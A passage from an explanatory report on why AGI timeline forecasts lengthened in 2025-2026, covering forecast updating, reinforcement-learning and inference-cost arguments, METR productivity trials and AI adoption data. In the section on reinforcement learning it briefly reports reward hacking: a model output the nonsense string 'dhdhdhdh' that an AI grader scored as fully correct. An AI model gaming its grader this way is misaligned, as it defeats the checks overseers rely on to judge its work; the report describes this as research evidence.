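These add up to 0.40. Dividing each by that total gives new probabilities of 25%, 70% and 5%. The same method for the first forecaster, who had given the trend 80% and a stall 10%, leads to these forecasts:

| | First forecaster (expected the trend) | Second forecaster (expected acceleration) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of acceleration | 10%, then 3% | 50%, then 25% |
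| Chance of a stall | 10%, then 3% | 10%, then 5% |
| AGI by the end of 2028 | 12%, then 11% | 24%, then 17% |
| AGI by the end of 2040 | 68%, then 69% | 76%, then 73% |

The first forecaster should hardly change the forecast, except to become slightly more confident of AGI by 2040, because a stall now looks less likely. The second should cut almost a third from the chance of AGI by 2028 but barely change the longer-term forecast. Greenblatt's revision that month was similar, with a large cut for the years before 2029 and a small one for 2033.

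Forecasters also had to avoid counting the same progress twice. Someone who had already moved their dates earlier because of o3 had no reason to expect another jump of that size four months later just because OpenAI used the name "GPT-5". Someone who had taken GPT-4.5 as a sign that AI was about to stall should have shortened their timeline in August, since OpenAI had made a much better model without a bigger training run.

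The median date for AGI on Metaculus moved 11 months later between 9 August and the end of October. In early August, Metaculus users gave AGI only a 25% chance of arriving before November 2027, so few of them can have expected a dramatic acceleration. GPT-5's scores alone would justify only a small part of the 11-month shift. If the users were reasoning well, most of the shift must have come from other evidence about where AI progress was heading.

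## Which technical arguments made researchers expect slower progress in 2025?

In the second half of 2025, researchers who expected slower progress relied mainly on four technical arguments. First, reasoning models had become much better at mathematics and code, but not at messier work. Second, much of their improvement came from thinking longer, which costs money every time someone uses them. Third, they didn't learn on the job as people do. Fourth, AI companies couldn't keep adding computing power at the same rate beyond about 2030. The evidence for the first two was new in 2025, while the other two were older concerns that people began to take more seriously. By July 2026 the argument about thinking time was much weaker, but the other three were still in dispute.

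### Skills that didn't spread

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, such as a mathematical answer or a program that has to pass tests. Companies therefore trained their reasoning models mainly on mathematics and code, and many people in the industry hoped the models would also improve at work that is harder to check. According to Wiblin, they had a good precedent, because when companies trained earlier models to follow instructions, the improvement carried over to almost everything users asked for.

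During 2025 it became clear that reasoning skills weren't spreading in the same way. The new models were far better at mathematics, logic and coding, but they still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his AGI timeline. He had seen the spread of reasoning skills as one way progress might become very fast, and he now thought the evidence had basically ruled it out. Like Greenblatt's August revision, this mostly lowers the probability of the earliest dates.

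In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord hypothesized that reinforcement learning teaches narrow tasks in great depth, while pretraining improves models more broadly. Pretraining covers nearly every subject people have written about, so a company that wanted a better programmer also got a model that knew more about Ming dynasty politics. DeepMind's early reinforcement learning programs became far better than people at Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder for a program to learn another. Its Go program could beat any human but couldn't play noughts and crosses. If Ord is right, a high benchmark score is now weaker evidence about skills the company didn't train.

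Karpathy had a similar experience when he wrote nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines for building a simple version of ChatGPT. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that coding agents had been of little use on the project. The agents were good at code that appears often on the internet, but Karpathy had written his own method for coordinating eight chips, and they kept trying to replace it with the standard one. He said this was part of the reason for his longer timelines, since building better AI means writing code that nobody has written before.

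Companies can also train models directly on messier work. Wiblin expected that if the coding agents of late 2025 proved as useful as people hoped, it would be because Anthropic had trained them for independent work, not because they had learned it from training on mathematics. This route is slower because the company has to train the model separately for each new skill. *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Grilo, 2026) reposts an essay in which Patel argues that if companies were close to an AI that learned as people do, they wouldn't need to train it on one checkable task after another. That is a fair point about how AI learns now, but a company might still use this laborious method to build the AI that discovers a better one.

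The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Wiblin reports large gains on GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-defined office tasks from 44 professions. In September 2025 the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026 graders preferred the human's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, although by then the graders were AI systems. Models did much worse when they had to run a whole business. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, their final balance rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, but the test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. An AI that managed a real café in Stockholm kept it open, but the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

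So AI was improving at both checkable tasks and other work. No test can yet compare the two rates of improvement, and Wiblin considers this one of the biggest gaps in the evidence about AGI timelines. The companies may know from their own experiments how much training on checkable tasks improves AI at other work, but they haven't published the answer.

Among the forecasters with recorded dates, Kokotajlo came closest to citing this argument when he moved his median because of the gap between benchmarks and real work. But he did so in February 2025, before most of the year's evidence on reasoning models existed.

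### How much came from thinking longer?

A reasoning model can beat its predecessor because it reasons better or because it has more time to reason. The difference matters for forecasts because only the extra time makes every answer more expensive.

In October 2025, Ord tried to separate the gains from better reasoning and from longer reasoning in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. He compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier version of Sonnet, which he assumed it was built from. He plotted how the reasoning model's score rose as it wrote more tokens, and the older model's score lay somewhat below that line. Ord attributed the gap at equal length to better reasoning, and the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning.

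| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from thinking longer | Share from thinking longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers had used the same data and attributed about half of the gain to each cause. They treated the reasoning model with its thinking switched off as a model that didn't think. Ord's figures are higher because, even in that setting, the reasoning model worked through problems at about twice the length of the older model.

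The shares come from a single pair of models, both from the first months of the reasoning era. The extra thinking also depended on training, because reinforcement learning taught Sonnet 3.7 to make good use of up to 30 times as many tokens. Letting the older model run for longer would not necessarily have produced most of the gains.

Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. A company might have been spending $100 million on training a model and another $100 million on answering questions. If its new model writes 30 times as much for each answer, the company would spend $101 million on training and $3 billion on answering the same number of questions.

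In January 2026, Wiblin described the gain from longer thinking as mostly a one-off. Companies could go from no thinking time to about a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips for them to go on to ten minutes and then 100 for ordinary questions.

### What more reinforcement learning would buy

If longer thinking was too expensive, companies could try to train better reasoning instead. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, estimated the price of this from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both show AIME scores. When OpenAI used 100 times more computation for each answer, the score rose from about 20% to 80%. When it used 100 times more for reinforcement learning, the score rose from about 33% to 66%. Since a factor of 100 is two tenfold increases, each tenfold increase gave:

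- for longer thinking, 60 ÷ 2 = 30 points
- for more reinforcement learning, 33 ÷ 2 = 16.5 points

To gain 60 points through reinforcement learning, OpenAI would therefore need 60 ÷ 16.5 = 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times as much computation. Ord rounds this to four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times. A later OpenAI graph supports the rounding because it shows o1 and o3 rising from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases.

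Ord then compared reinforcement learning with pretraining, which increased a hundredfold between GPT generations. Earlier research suggested that a model would need about 1,000 times more thinking, or three tenfold increases, to match the benefit of one such increase in pretraining. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as thinking does, it would need six, a millionfold increase, to provide the same benefit.

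This didn't matter at first, because companies were using so little reinforcement learning. The next table sets the cost of pretraining at 1 and increases reinforcement learning tenfold in each row. Ord estimates that each tenfold increase improves the model about as much as letting it think three times as long.

| Cost of reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
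| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Raising reinforcement learning compute from 0.01 to 0.1 times pretraining compute adds little to the total, and Ord uses those figures to illustrate the move from o1 to o3. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its model Grok 4 had already reached that point. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far from it. He expected that they might manage one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 without adding much to total compute.

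A jump the size of a GPT generation would then need a million times the computation used to train Grok 4. xAI trained that model in a data centre with 200,000 chips. According to Ord, the company would have to replace each chip with five data centres of the same size and use five years' worth of the world's electricity.

### One bit per attempt

Ord also had a theoretical reason to expect poor returns. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token and immediately finds out whether it was right. Late in training, when it can already guess most of the text, he estimates that each token still teaches it about three bits of information. (One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

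In reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether its answer was correct. That result is worth one bit at most, and only if the model had a 50% chance of success. If it succeeds 90% of the time, the result is less of a surprise and carries about 0.47 bits:

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47

For the long mathematical problems of the o1 period, Ord assumes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Pretraining on that many tokens provides about 30,000 bits of information, while reinforcement learning provides one. For programming tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses a million tokens per attempt, which raises the ratio to about three million to one. The ratio grows further as companies train models for longer projects.

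Karpathy made the same complaint to Patel and described the training as "sucking supervision through a straw". If an attempt reaches the right answer, the training reinforces every step in it, including the mistaken ones. Developers could in theory grade each step, but they would need another AI to do the grading, and the model can learn to produce bad steps that the grader scores highly. In one case Karpathy described, a model seemed to have solved every mathematics problem, but it was producing the nonsense string "dhdhdhdh", to which the grader gave full marks.

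Ord warns against taking the ratio too literally, because it limits how much a model could learn, not how much it does learn, and some information is worth more than the rest. Knowing whether a program works, for example, is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty website comment. Reinforcement learning still produced large gains in 2025. The theory fits his estimates from OpenAI's graphs but doesn't independently confirm the factor of a million.

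### Is AI labour getting more expensive?

In December, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* applied the argument to METR's time horizons. It used a METR graph to estimate what AI agents cost per hour of human work they replaced, with a human software engineer costing $120 an hour. The agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their most efficient, but far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 for a task that a person would do for $180, and it failed half the time.

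Ord concluded that time horizons were growing partly because people were spending unsustainable amounts on computation, and that practical uses of AI would fall further behind the trend. He called the evidence for these conclusions moderate. He also suspected that METR's prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that larger tasks cost more whether an AI or a human does them. Suppose a one-hour task costs $3.60 with an AI and $120 with a human, and an eight-hour task costs $28.80 with an AI and $960 with a human. Both costs rise eightfold, so the AI still costs 3% as much as the human. AI would come closer to being uneconomic only if that percentage rose. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 had come without such a rise, but the graphs in its post used invented numbers.

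According to Wiblin, Redwood later found that the cost of a successful AI run on METR's tasks had stayed around 3% of the human cost as the tasks became longer. AI systems were writing hundreds or thousands of times more tokens than a few years earlier, mainly because people were giving them much bigger tasks. Each token had also become somewhat cheaper.

This result is compatible with most of Ord's figures. At their most efficient, the agents in his analysis cost 40 cents to $40 an hour, which is 0.3% to 33% of the human wage. His highest prices came from the limits of each model's ability, where slightly more success takes much more computation. But Redwood's finding contradicts the conclusion that mattered for AGI timelines, that AI was becoming more expensive relative to people.

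In July 2026 Wiblin withdrew part of his January argument because of this analysis. He no longer expected the cost of thinking to hold AI back much over the next few years, though he noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark. He also saw that, given the 3% figure, a company could let an AI think 30 times longer about an important task and still pay no more than it would pay a person. That would be another one-off gain, and possibly a small one.

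Redwood's finding doesn't affect Ord's estimate for reinforcement learning, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes that too. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis of its o1 graphs, and Ord had only a few points to measure. In another group's experiments, at a much smaller scale, a better algorithm more than doubled the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. If a company could double the gain in Ord's calculation, it would need 1,000 times more reinforcement learning for a GPT-sized jump, rather than a million times more. That would still be very expensive, but the difference shows that the exact number is unreliable.

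Epoch AI also points out that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell to about a third in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold each year, so an ability that is too expensive when it first appears may be affordable a year or two later.

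Ord's calculations were new, but they appeared too late to explain much of the lengthening. Ord (2025) raised the subject in February, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, but published his measurements between October and December. By then the individual forecasters had made their summer revisions, and most of the move on Metaculus was over. Wiblin, the forecaster who relied on Ord most openly, said even in January that he wasn't very confident in the reasoning, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when the old method stopped producing gains.

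### Models that don't learn on the job

Patel published the best-known version of the learning argument on 2 June 2025, in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had spent more than 100 hours trying to get language models to help with podcast tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, which was impressive but not good enough to replace his human editors.

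A new employee might also start at five out of ten, but after six months they would know what the audience liked and which mistakes to avoid. Models lack this ability, which researchers call continual learning, so their users can only write better instructions. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong. Models do adapt during a conversation, and Patel found that their suggestions improved after he had rewritten a few paragraphs, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended.

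Patel said the experience had lengthened his timelines, though he didn't give his earlier dates. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any office job as easily as a person by 2032. He thought less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped immediately. But he expected very rapid change once AI could learn on the job, because many copies of a model could do different jobs and pool what they learned.

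An *AI 2027* co-author replied that his dates and Patel's weren't very different. He also had a median of 2028 for roughly the ability that Patel's tax example required. He then expected superhuman coders to speed up AI research so much that an idea otherwise expected in 2032 would arrive later in 2028. As a clumsy substitute until then, companies could retrain their models on data from real work every week, and eventually every day. His reply therefore depends on a sharp speedup in AI research, which Patel didn't assume.

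Greenblatt, whose median was also around 2032, thought Patel had exaggerated the difference between how people and machines learn. In his view, people also learn by noticing what went well and adjusting. AI systems were worse at judging their own work and needed far more examples, but they were improving in both respects. He also doubted that learning was the main obstacle for AI in most jobs. On software tasks that take a person three hours, models usually failed because they got confused or acted badly as agents.

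Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before it could learn as efficiently as the best humans. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, while companies would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, over 3,000 times as many. If AI could learn as much from each calculation as a person does, companies would already have enough chips for a vastly superhuman system. On this view, AI could automate AI research without continual learning, so the lack of continual learning is a weaker reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

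### Karpathy's decade

In October, Karpathy explained to Patel why agents that a company could use like an employee or an intern would take a decade. He said existing agents weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input, were poor at using a computer, and lacked continual learning, so they didn't remember what people told them. He doubted that continual learning would emerge from more training. He said people seem to turn the day's experience into lasting knowledge while they sleep, but a language model starts every session from the same point.

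Karpathy's date was an intuition. In about 15 years in AI, he had seen researchers try to build complete agents too early, including in his own project at OpenAI. He thought the remaining problems were solvable but difficult, and said "it just feels like a decade to me". FutureSearch considered his case against short timelines better than its own, at least for AI experts. Two months later, Karpathy was much more impressed by the new coding agents.

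Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, questioned the whole approach behind language models, which Karpathy considered a sound foundation with important parts missing. In Karpathy's account, Sutton wants a single algorithm that learns everything from its own experience, as an animal seems to. Karpathy thought this comparison was misleading because evolution has already built some abilities into animals' brains, which is why a newborn zebra can run within minutes. He regarded pretraining as a crude replacement for evolution.

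In November, Ilya Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this a fundamental problem. His argument is closer to the doubts about whether skills transfer to other tasks than to Patel's complaint about memory.

Sutton, Sutskever and Karpathy all gave these interviews on Patel's podcast, and Patel already believed that continual learning was a major obstacle. Wiblin says Patel's interviews dominated the industry's discussion that autumn. Their popularity helps explain the change in mood, but the three men's opinions aren't independent measurements of how far away AGI was. None of the three has an earlier date on record that would show his forecast had lengthened.

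Wiblin lists continual learning among the old worries that people took more seriously in the second half of 2025, because another year had passed without much visible progress on it. By mid-2026, coding agents had become useful even though, as far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved the problem, so the lack of progress looked less important. Continual learning may still matter for an AI that has to replace an employee completely.

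### When computing power stops growing so fast

In his Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel also explained why AGI might take much longer if it doesn't arrive soon. Companies had been increasing the computation they used to train the leading models more than fourfold each year. He argued that they couldn't keep up this pace beyond 2030 because they would run short of chips, electricity and eventually money. Progress would then depend mostly on better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easy improvements.

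Computation that grows fourfold a year for five years increases about 1,000-fold. If growth then slowed to 50% a year, the next 1,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

Wiblin places the critical period between 2028 and 2032. AI can grow faster than the chip industry as long as it can take chips, power and skilled staff from other uses. At recent growth rates, it would be using a large share of all three by 2032. Training a single model might by then cost $1 trillion or even $10 trillion, and investors would want strong evidence that it could replace human labour on a huge scale.

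The argument was familiar before 2025. In a June newsletter, 80,000 Hours (2025) repeated its earlier view that such limits would probably appear by 2030. Slower growth in chips and staff also accounted for about a year of the shift in the AI Futures Project's December model.

Events in 2026 didn't weaken the argument. Wiblin reported in July that the world's AI computing power was tripling every year, while the number of machines that print the chips was growing only about 20% a year. The rental price of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, had risen by half since December, which suggests demand was growing even faster than supply.

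AI might compensate by finding better algorithms itself, but it would need chips to test them. Wiblin thinks that if Anthropic replaced its entire staff with AI, its research might only double in speed. He thinks it could also become 10 or 20 times faster, and he doesn't claim to know which.

A forecaster who accepts the argument has to give AGI a different yearly chance of arriving before and after 2030. Suppose that at the start of 2026 two forecasters give AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year, provided it hasn't arrived already. One keeps that figure indefinitely, while the other lowers it to 3% from 2031, when growth in computing power slows.

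| | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Median at the start of 2026 | Median at the start of 2027, if AGI hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every year | 41% | 2032 | 2033 |
| 10% a year to 2030, then 3% | 41% | 2036 | 2039 |

Both forecasters give AGI the same chance of arriving by 2030, so they should be equally worried about the near future. But after one uneventful year, the second forecaster's median moves about three and a half years later, because one of the only five years in which AGI was fairly likely has passed.

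Metaculus users may have reasoned partly this way in 2025, when they moved their late dates much further than their early ones. But they may just have become less certain, which would have produced the same pattern.

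## What did studies of company pilots and worker productivity find?

In the summer of 2025, two studies suggested that AI was doing much less for companies and workers than most people assumed. A report from an MIT project became famous for the claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail, but its data don't support that figure. A small randomised trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it. The trial was good evidence about the tools of early 2025, but by early 2026 METR thought AI was probably helping programmers more than it had then.

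The share of large American firms using AI slipped between June and August 2025, and the share of companies reporting any effect on profits was no higher in mid-2026 than a year earlier. But spending on AI kept growing. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was seven times its revenue for all of 2025.

### Where the 95% came from

Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Divide*, reported on research they did between January and June 2025 for Project NANDA, which grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops ways for AI agents to work together. They interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. They counted general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT separately from tools that a company builds or buys for a particular task:

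| | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% is everyone outside the 5% in the bottom row. In their summary, the authors treat these figures as shares of all organisations, so the 95% includes the 80% that never piloted a task-specific tool. Of the 20% that did run a pilot, a quarter succeeded (5 ÷ 20), so the failure rate was 75%, compared with 20% for general-purpose chatbots. The authors say the percentages come from individual interviews. If the percentages are shares of the 52 organisations, 5% is two or three of them.

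The 5% figure also has several meanings in the paper. In one place, it is the share of organisations getting any return. Elsewhere, it is the share of pilots "extracting millions in value", the share of custom tools that reach production, or the share of companies that use AI tools at scale.

The GenAI Divide defines success in two ways. In a note to the chart, a task-specific tool succeeded if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. A tool that saved a little money would fail by that standard, yet the paper says that 95% of organisations got "zero return". In the appendix, a tool succeeded if the company deployed it beyond the pilot and could measure its performance.

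The authors measured financial returns six months after each pilot. Since the research ended in June 2025, any pilot measured on that schedule must have ended by December 2024, so the returns are weak evidence about the models of 2025. Large companies took nine months or longer to move from a pilot to full implementation. The authors acknowledge that six months may have been too short, which would make their reported success rates too low.

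The press left out most of these qualifications. On 18 August, Fortune (2025) wrote that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, which is another definition of success, and gave a different sample of 150 interviews and 350 employees. Three days later, Fortune (2025) reported that investors had treated the report as a judgment on AI as a whole and sold their shares.

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton School, read the report several times, found no support for the 95% figure, and called on NANDA to release its data or retract the claim. Raynovich (2025), in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, quotes him and adds that NANDA had an interest in the result because it promotes technology for the kind of agents the report recommends. Raynovich also has an interest, since his firm runs a database of more than 130 corporate AI projects, which he admits favours successful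 ones. A later investigation, excerpted in beSpacific's *How “95%” escaped into the world and why so many believed it*, also judged the number unreliable, after its author contacted the report's authors and MIT.

In October, a Wharton report found that 75% of companies were already getting a positive return from generative AI. Romero (2025) compares the two headlines in *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies*. Companies can't have changed that much in ten weeks, so most of the difference must come from whom the researchers asked and what they counted.

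The interviews in the NANDA report are more useful than its headline. Users complained that AI tools didn't learn from feedback and needed the same background information every time, which is close to Patel's complaint about continual learning. One lawyer's firm had paid $50,000 for a contract-analysis tool, but she preferred ChatGPT for first drafts. She didn't trust ChatGPT with important contracts, because it forgot her clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. Employees at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of the companies had bought a chatbot subscription. So the report is some evidence that custom AI tools had disappointed companies, but it doesn't show that their employees got nothing from AI.

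### METR's randomised trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a much more careful study in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

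Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task, allowing it for 136 tasks and forbidding it for 110. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, or none, but they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

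| Estimate | Effect of AI on the time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

If tasks take 19% longer, the uplift is 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is fairly good evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but its estimate of how much is imprecise.

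The recordings show that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code.

The setting was unusually hard for AI because the developers knew their code extremely well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they were most familiar with. Becker and colleagues warn that AI could still give a large speed-up on small new projects or unfamiliar code. Inexperience with the tools seems a weaker explanation, since the 44% of developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others.

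The researchers also expected better AI to change the result. In preliminary tests on several of the same projects, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution by themselves, but they left out things like documentation and important tests.

METR (2025) wrote in August that the more reliable lesson was that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. The trial supports that well, since even after weeks of experience the developers thought AI had helped when it had slowed them down. But the slowdown got more attention, and the result appeared just as forecasters were revising their dates. When Lifland moved his median to 2033 in July 2025, one reason he gave was evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down.

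### Why the follow-up probably understates the speed-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The results that METR (2026) published in February were more favourable to AI:

| Group | Change in time per task | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer | 0.84 |
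| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer | 1.22 |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer | 1.04 |

Both new intervals include zero, so the trial doesn't firmly establish a speed-up. But METR thinks its estimates are probably too low, because developers withheld the tasks that AI could help with most.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks, and each would take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour each on six of them and eight hours each on the other four. The ten tasks take 100 hours without AI and (6 × 9.5) + (4 × 2) = 65 hours with it, so the uplift is 100 ÷ 65 = 1.54. But the developer doesn't want to risk having to do those four tasks by hand, and submits only the other six to the trial. The trial then measures an uplift of 60 ÷ 57 = 1.05.

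Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back tasks in this way. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Other developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, so the study probably lost some of the people who benefited most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

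Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they had started an AI agent on it and worked on something else while they waited. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much.

Some people online announced that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that METR had called the data too unreliable to support that conclusion. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), puts the overall speed-up in the data at about 6%. An attempted correction for the missing tasks and developers raises its estimate to roughly 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect.

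In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers, who reported much larger gains. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. Respondents estimated smaller gains in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even if the project doesn't need one.

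These answers may also be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and the respondents may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

Survey respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. That is suspiciously close to what developers in the first trial believed, which was that AI saved them 20% of their time, an uplift of 1.25. The developers' measured uplift was 0.84, about two-thirds of what they believed. If the survey respondents exaggerated by the same proportion in March 2026, when they reported a doubling in value, the true figure would be about 1.3. This adjustment is rough because the survey asked about value and the trial measured time, but it suggests a moderate gain by early 2026.

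### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau provides the most regular measure of AI adoption. According to Gizmodo, it surveys about 1.2 million firms every two weeks and asks, among other things, whether they use AI.

Among companies with more than 250 employees, the share using AI fell from about 13.5% in June 2025 to about 12% at the end of August, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI adoption rate is declining among large companies*. The share also fell in most groups of smaller firms. The decline began about two months before OpenAI released GPT-5 and the press began covering the NANDA report, so neither can have started it.

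Adoption had been rising as expected until then. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms of all sizes said they planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June the actual rate was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026).

In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about use in "any business function". A bakery that used AI only for its advertising could now say yes, so comparisons between 2025 and 2026 have to allow for the change. In *Firms using AI*, Poleg therefore marks a break in his chart of the series and warns against attributing the whole jump to growth.

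With the new wording, 18% of firms said they used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that these firms employed 32% of workers. The share of firms is lower because a restaurant with four employees counts as much as a bank with 40,000. Firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* (2026) put it at 19.8% by 3 May.

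The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that AI use increased between December and May among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. About 37% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI, up from 12% the previous August. Much of that increase probably comes from the change in the survey question, so these figures can't show how quickly large firms recovered from the dip.

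### More agents, but no wider effect on profits

The consulting firm McKinsey asks about profits as well as use. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports its survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted between 4 May and 8 June. The 2025 figure for earnings comes from the previous year's report by Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025).

| Share of respondents | 2025 | 2026 |
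|---|---|---|
| At companies with revenue of at least $1 billion: company is scaling up AI agents | 27% | 40% |
| At smaller companies: company is scaling up AI agents | 22% | 22% |
| AI has had some effect on the company's earnings before interest and tax | 39% | 37% |
| AI accounts for at least 5% of those earnings and has brought "significant" value | About 6% | About 6% |

Large companies were using AI agents more, but the share of respondents who reported any effect on earnings hadn't grown. This measure could miss some progress, because a company that earned a little from AI in 2025 and much more in 2026 would be counted the same way in both years. But the share reporting large gains didn't grow either.

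Eight in ten respondents said that AI had improved their own productivity. Tinkoff and colleagues conclude that companies haven't yet turned individual gains into profits, and that they could do so by redesigning how people work. That is plausible, but McKinsey sells this kind of advice. METR's first trial suggests another explanation, that some of the reported gains aren't real.

Companies had also expected faster change. In 2025, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would reduce their company's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported a reduction. Even so, the share predicting a reduction over the next year rose to 39%.

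### What customers paid for AI

The AI companies' revenue grew much faster than any of these measures. Anthropic published its figures when it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and updated them the following week. The table combines numbers from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) and The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026), with the first quarter of 2026 worked out by subtraction.

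| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | $0.8 billion |
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion |
| July to September 2026 | About $17 billion |

The total for 2025 is more reliable than the quarterly figures, because American rules require audited annual accounts in such a filing but allow unaudited figures for part of a year. Revenue growth also slowed during 2026, from a factor of about 2.4 between the first and second quarters to 1.5 between the second and third.

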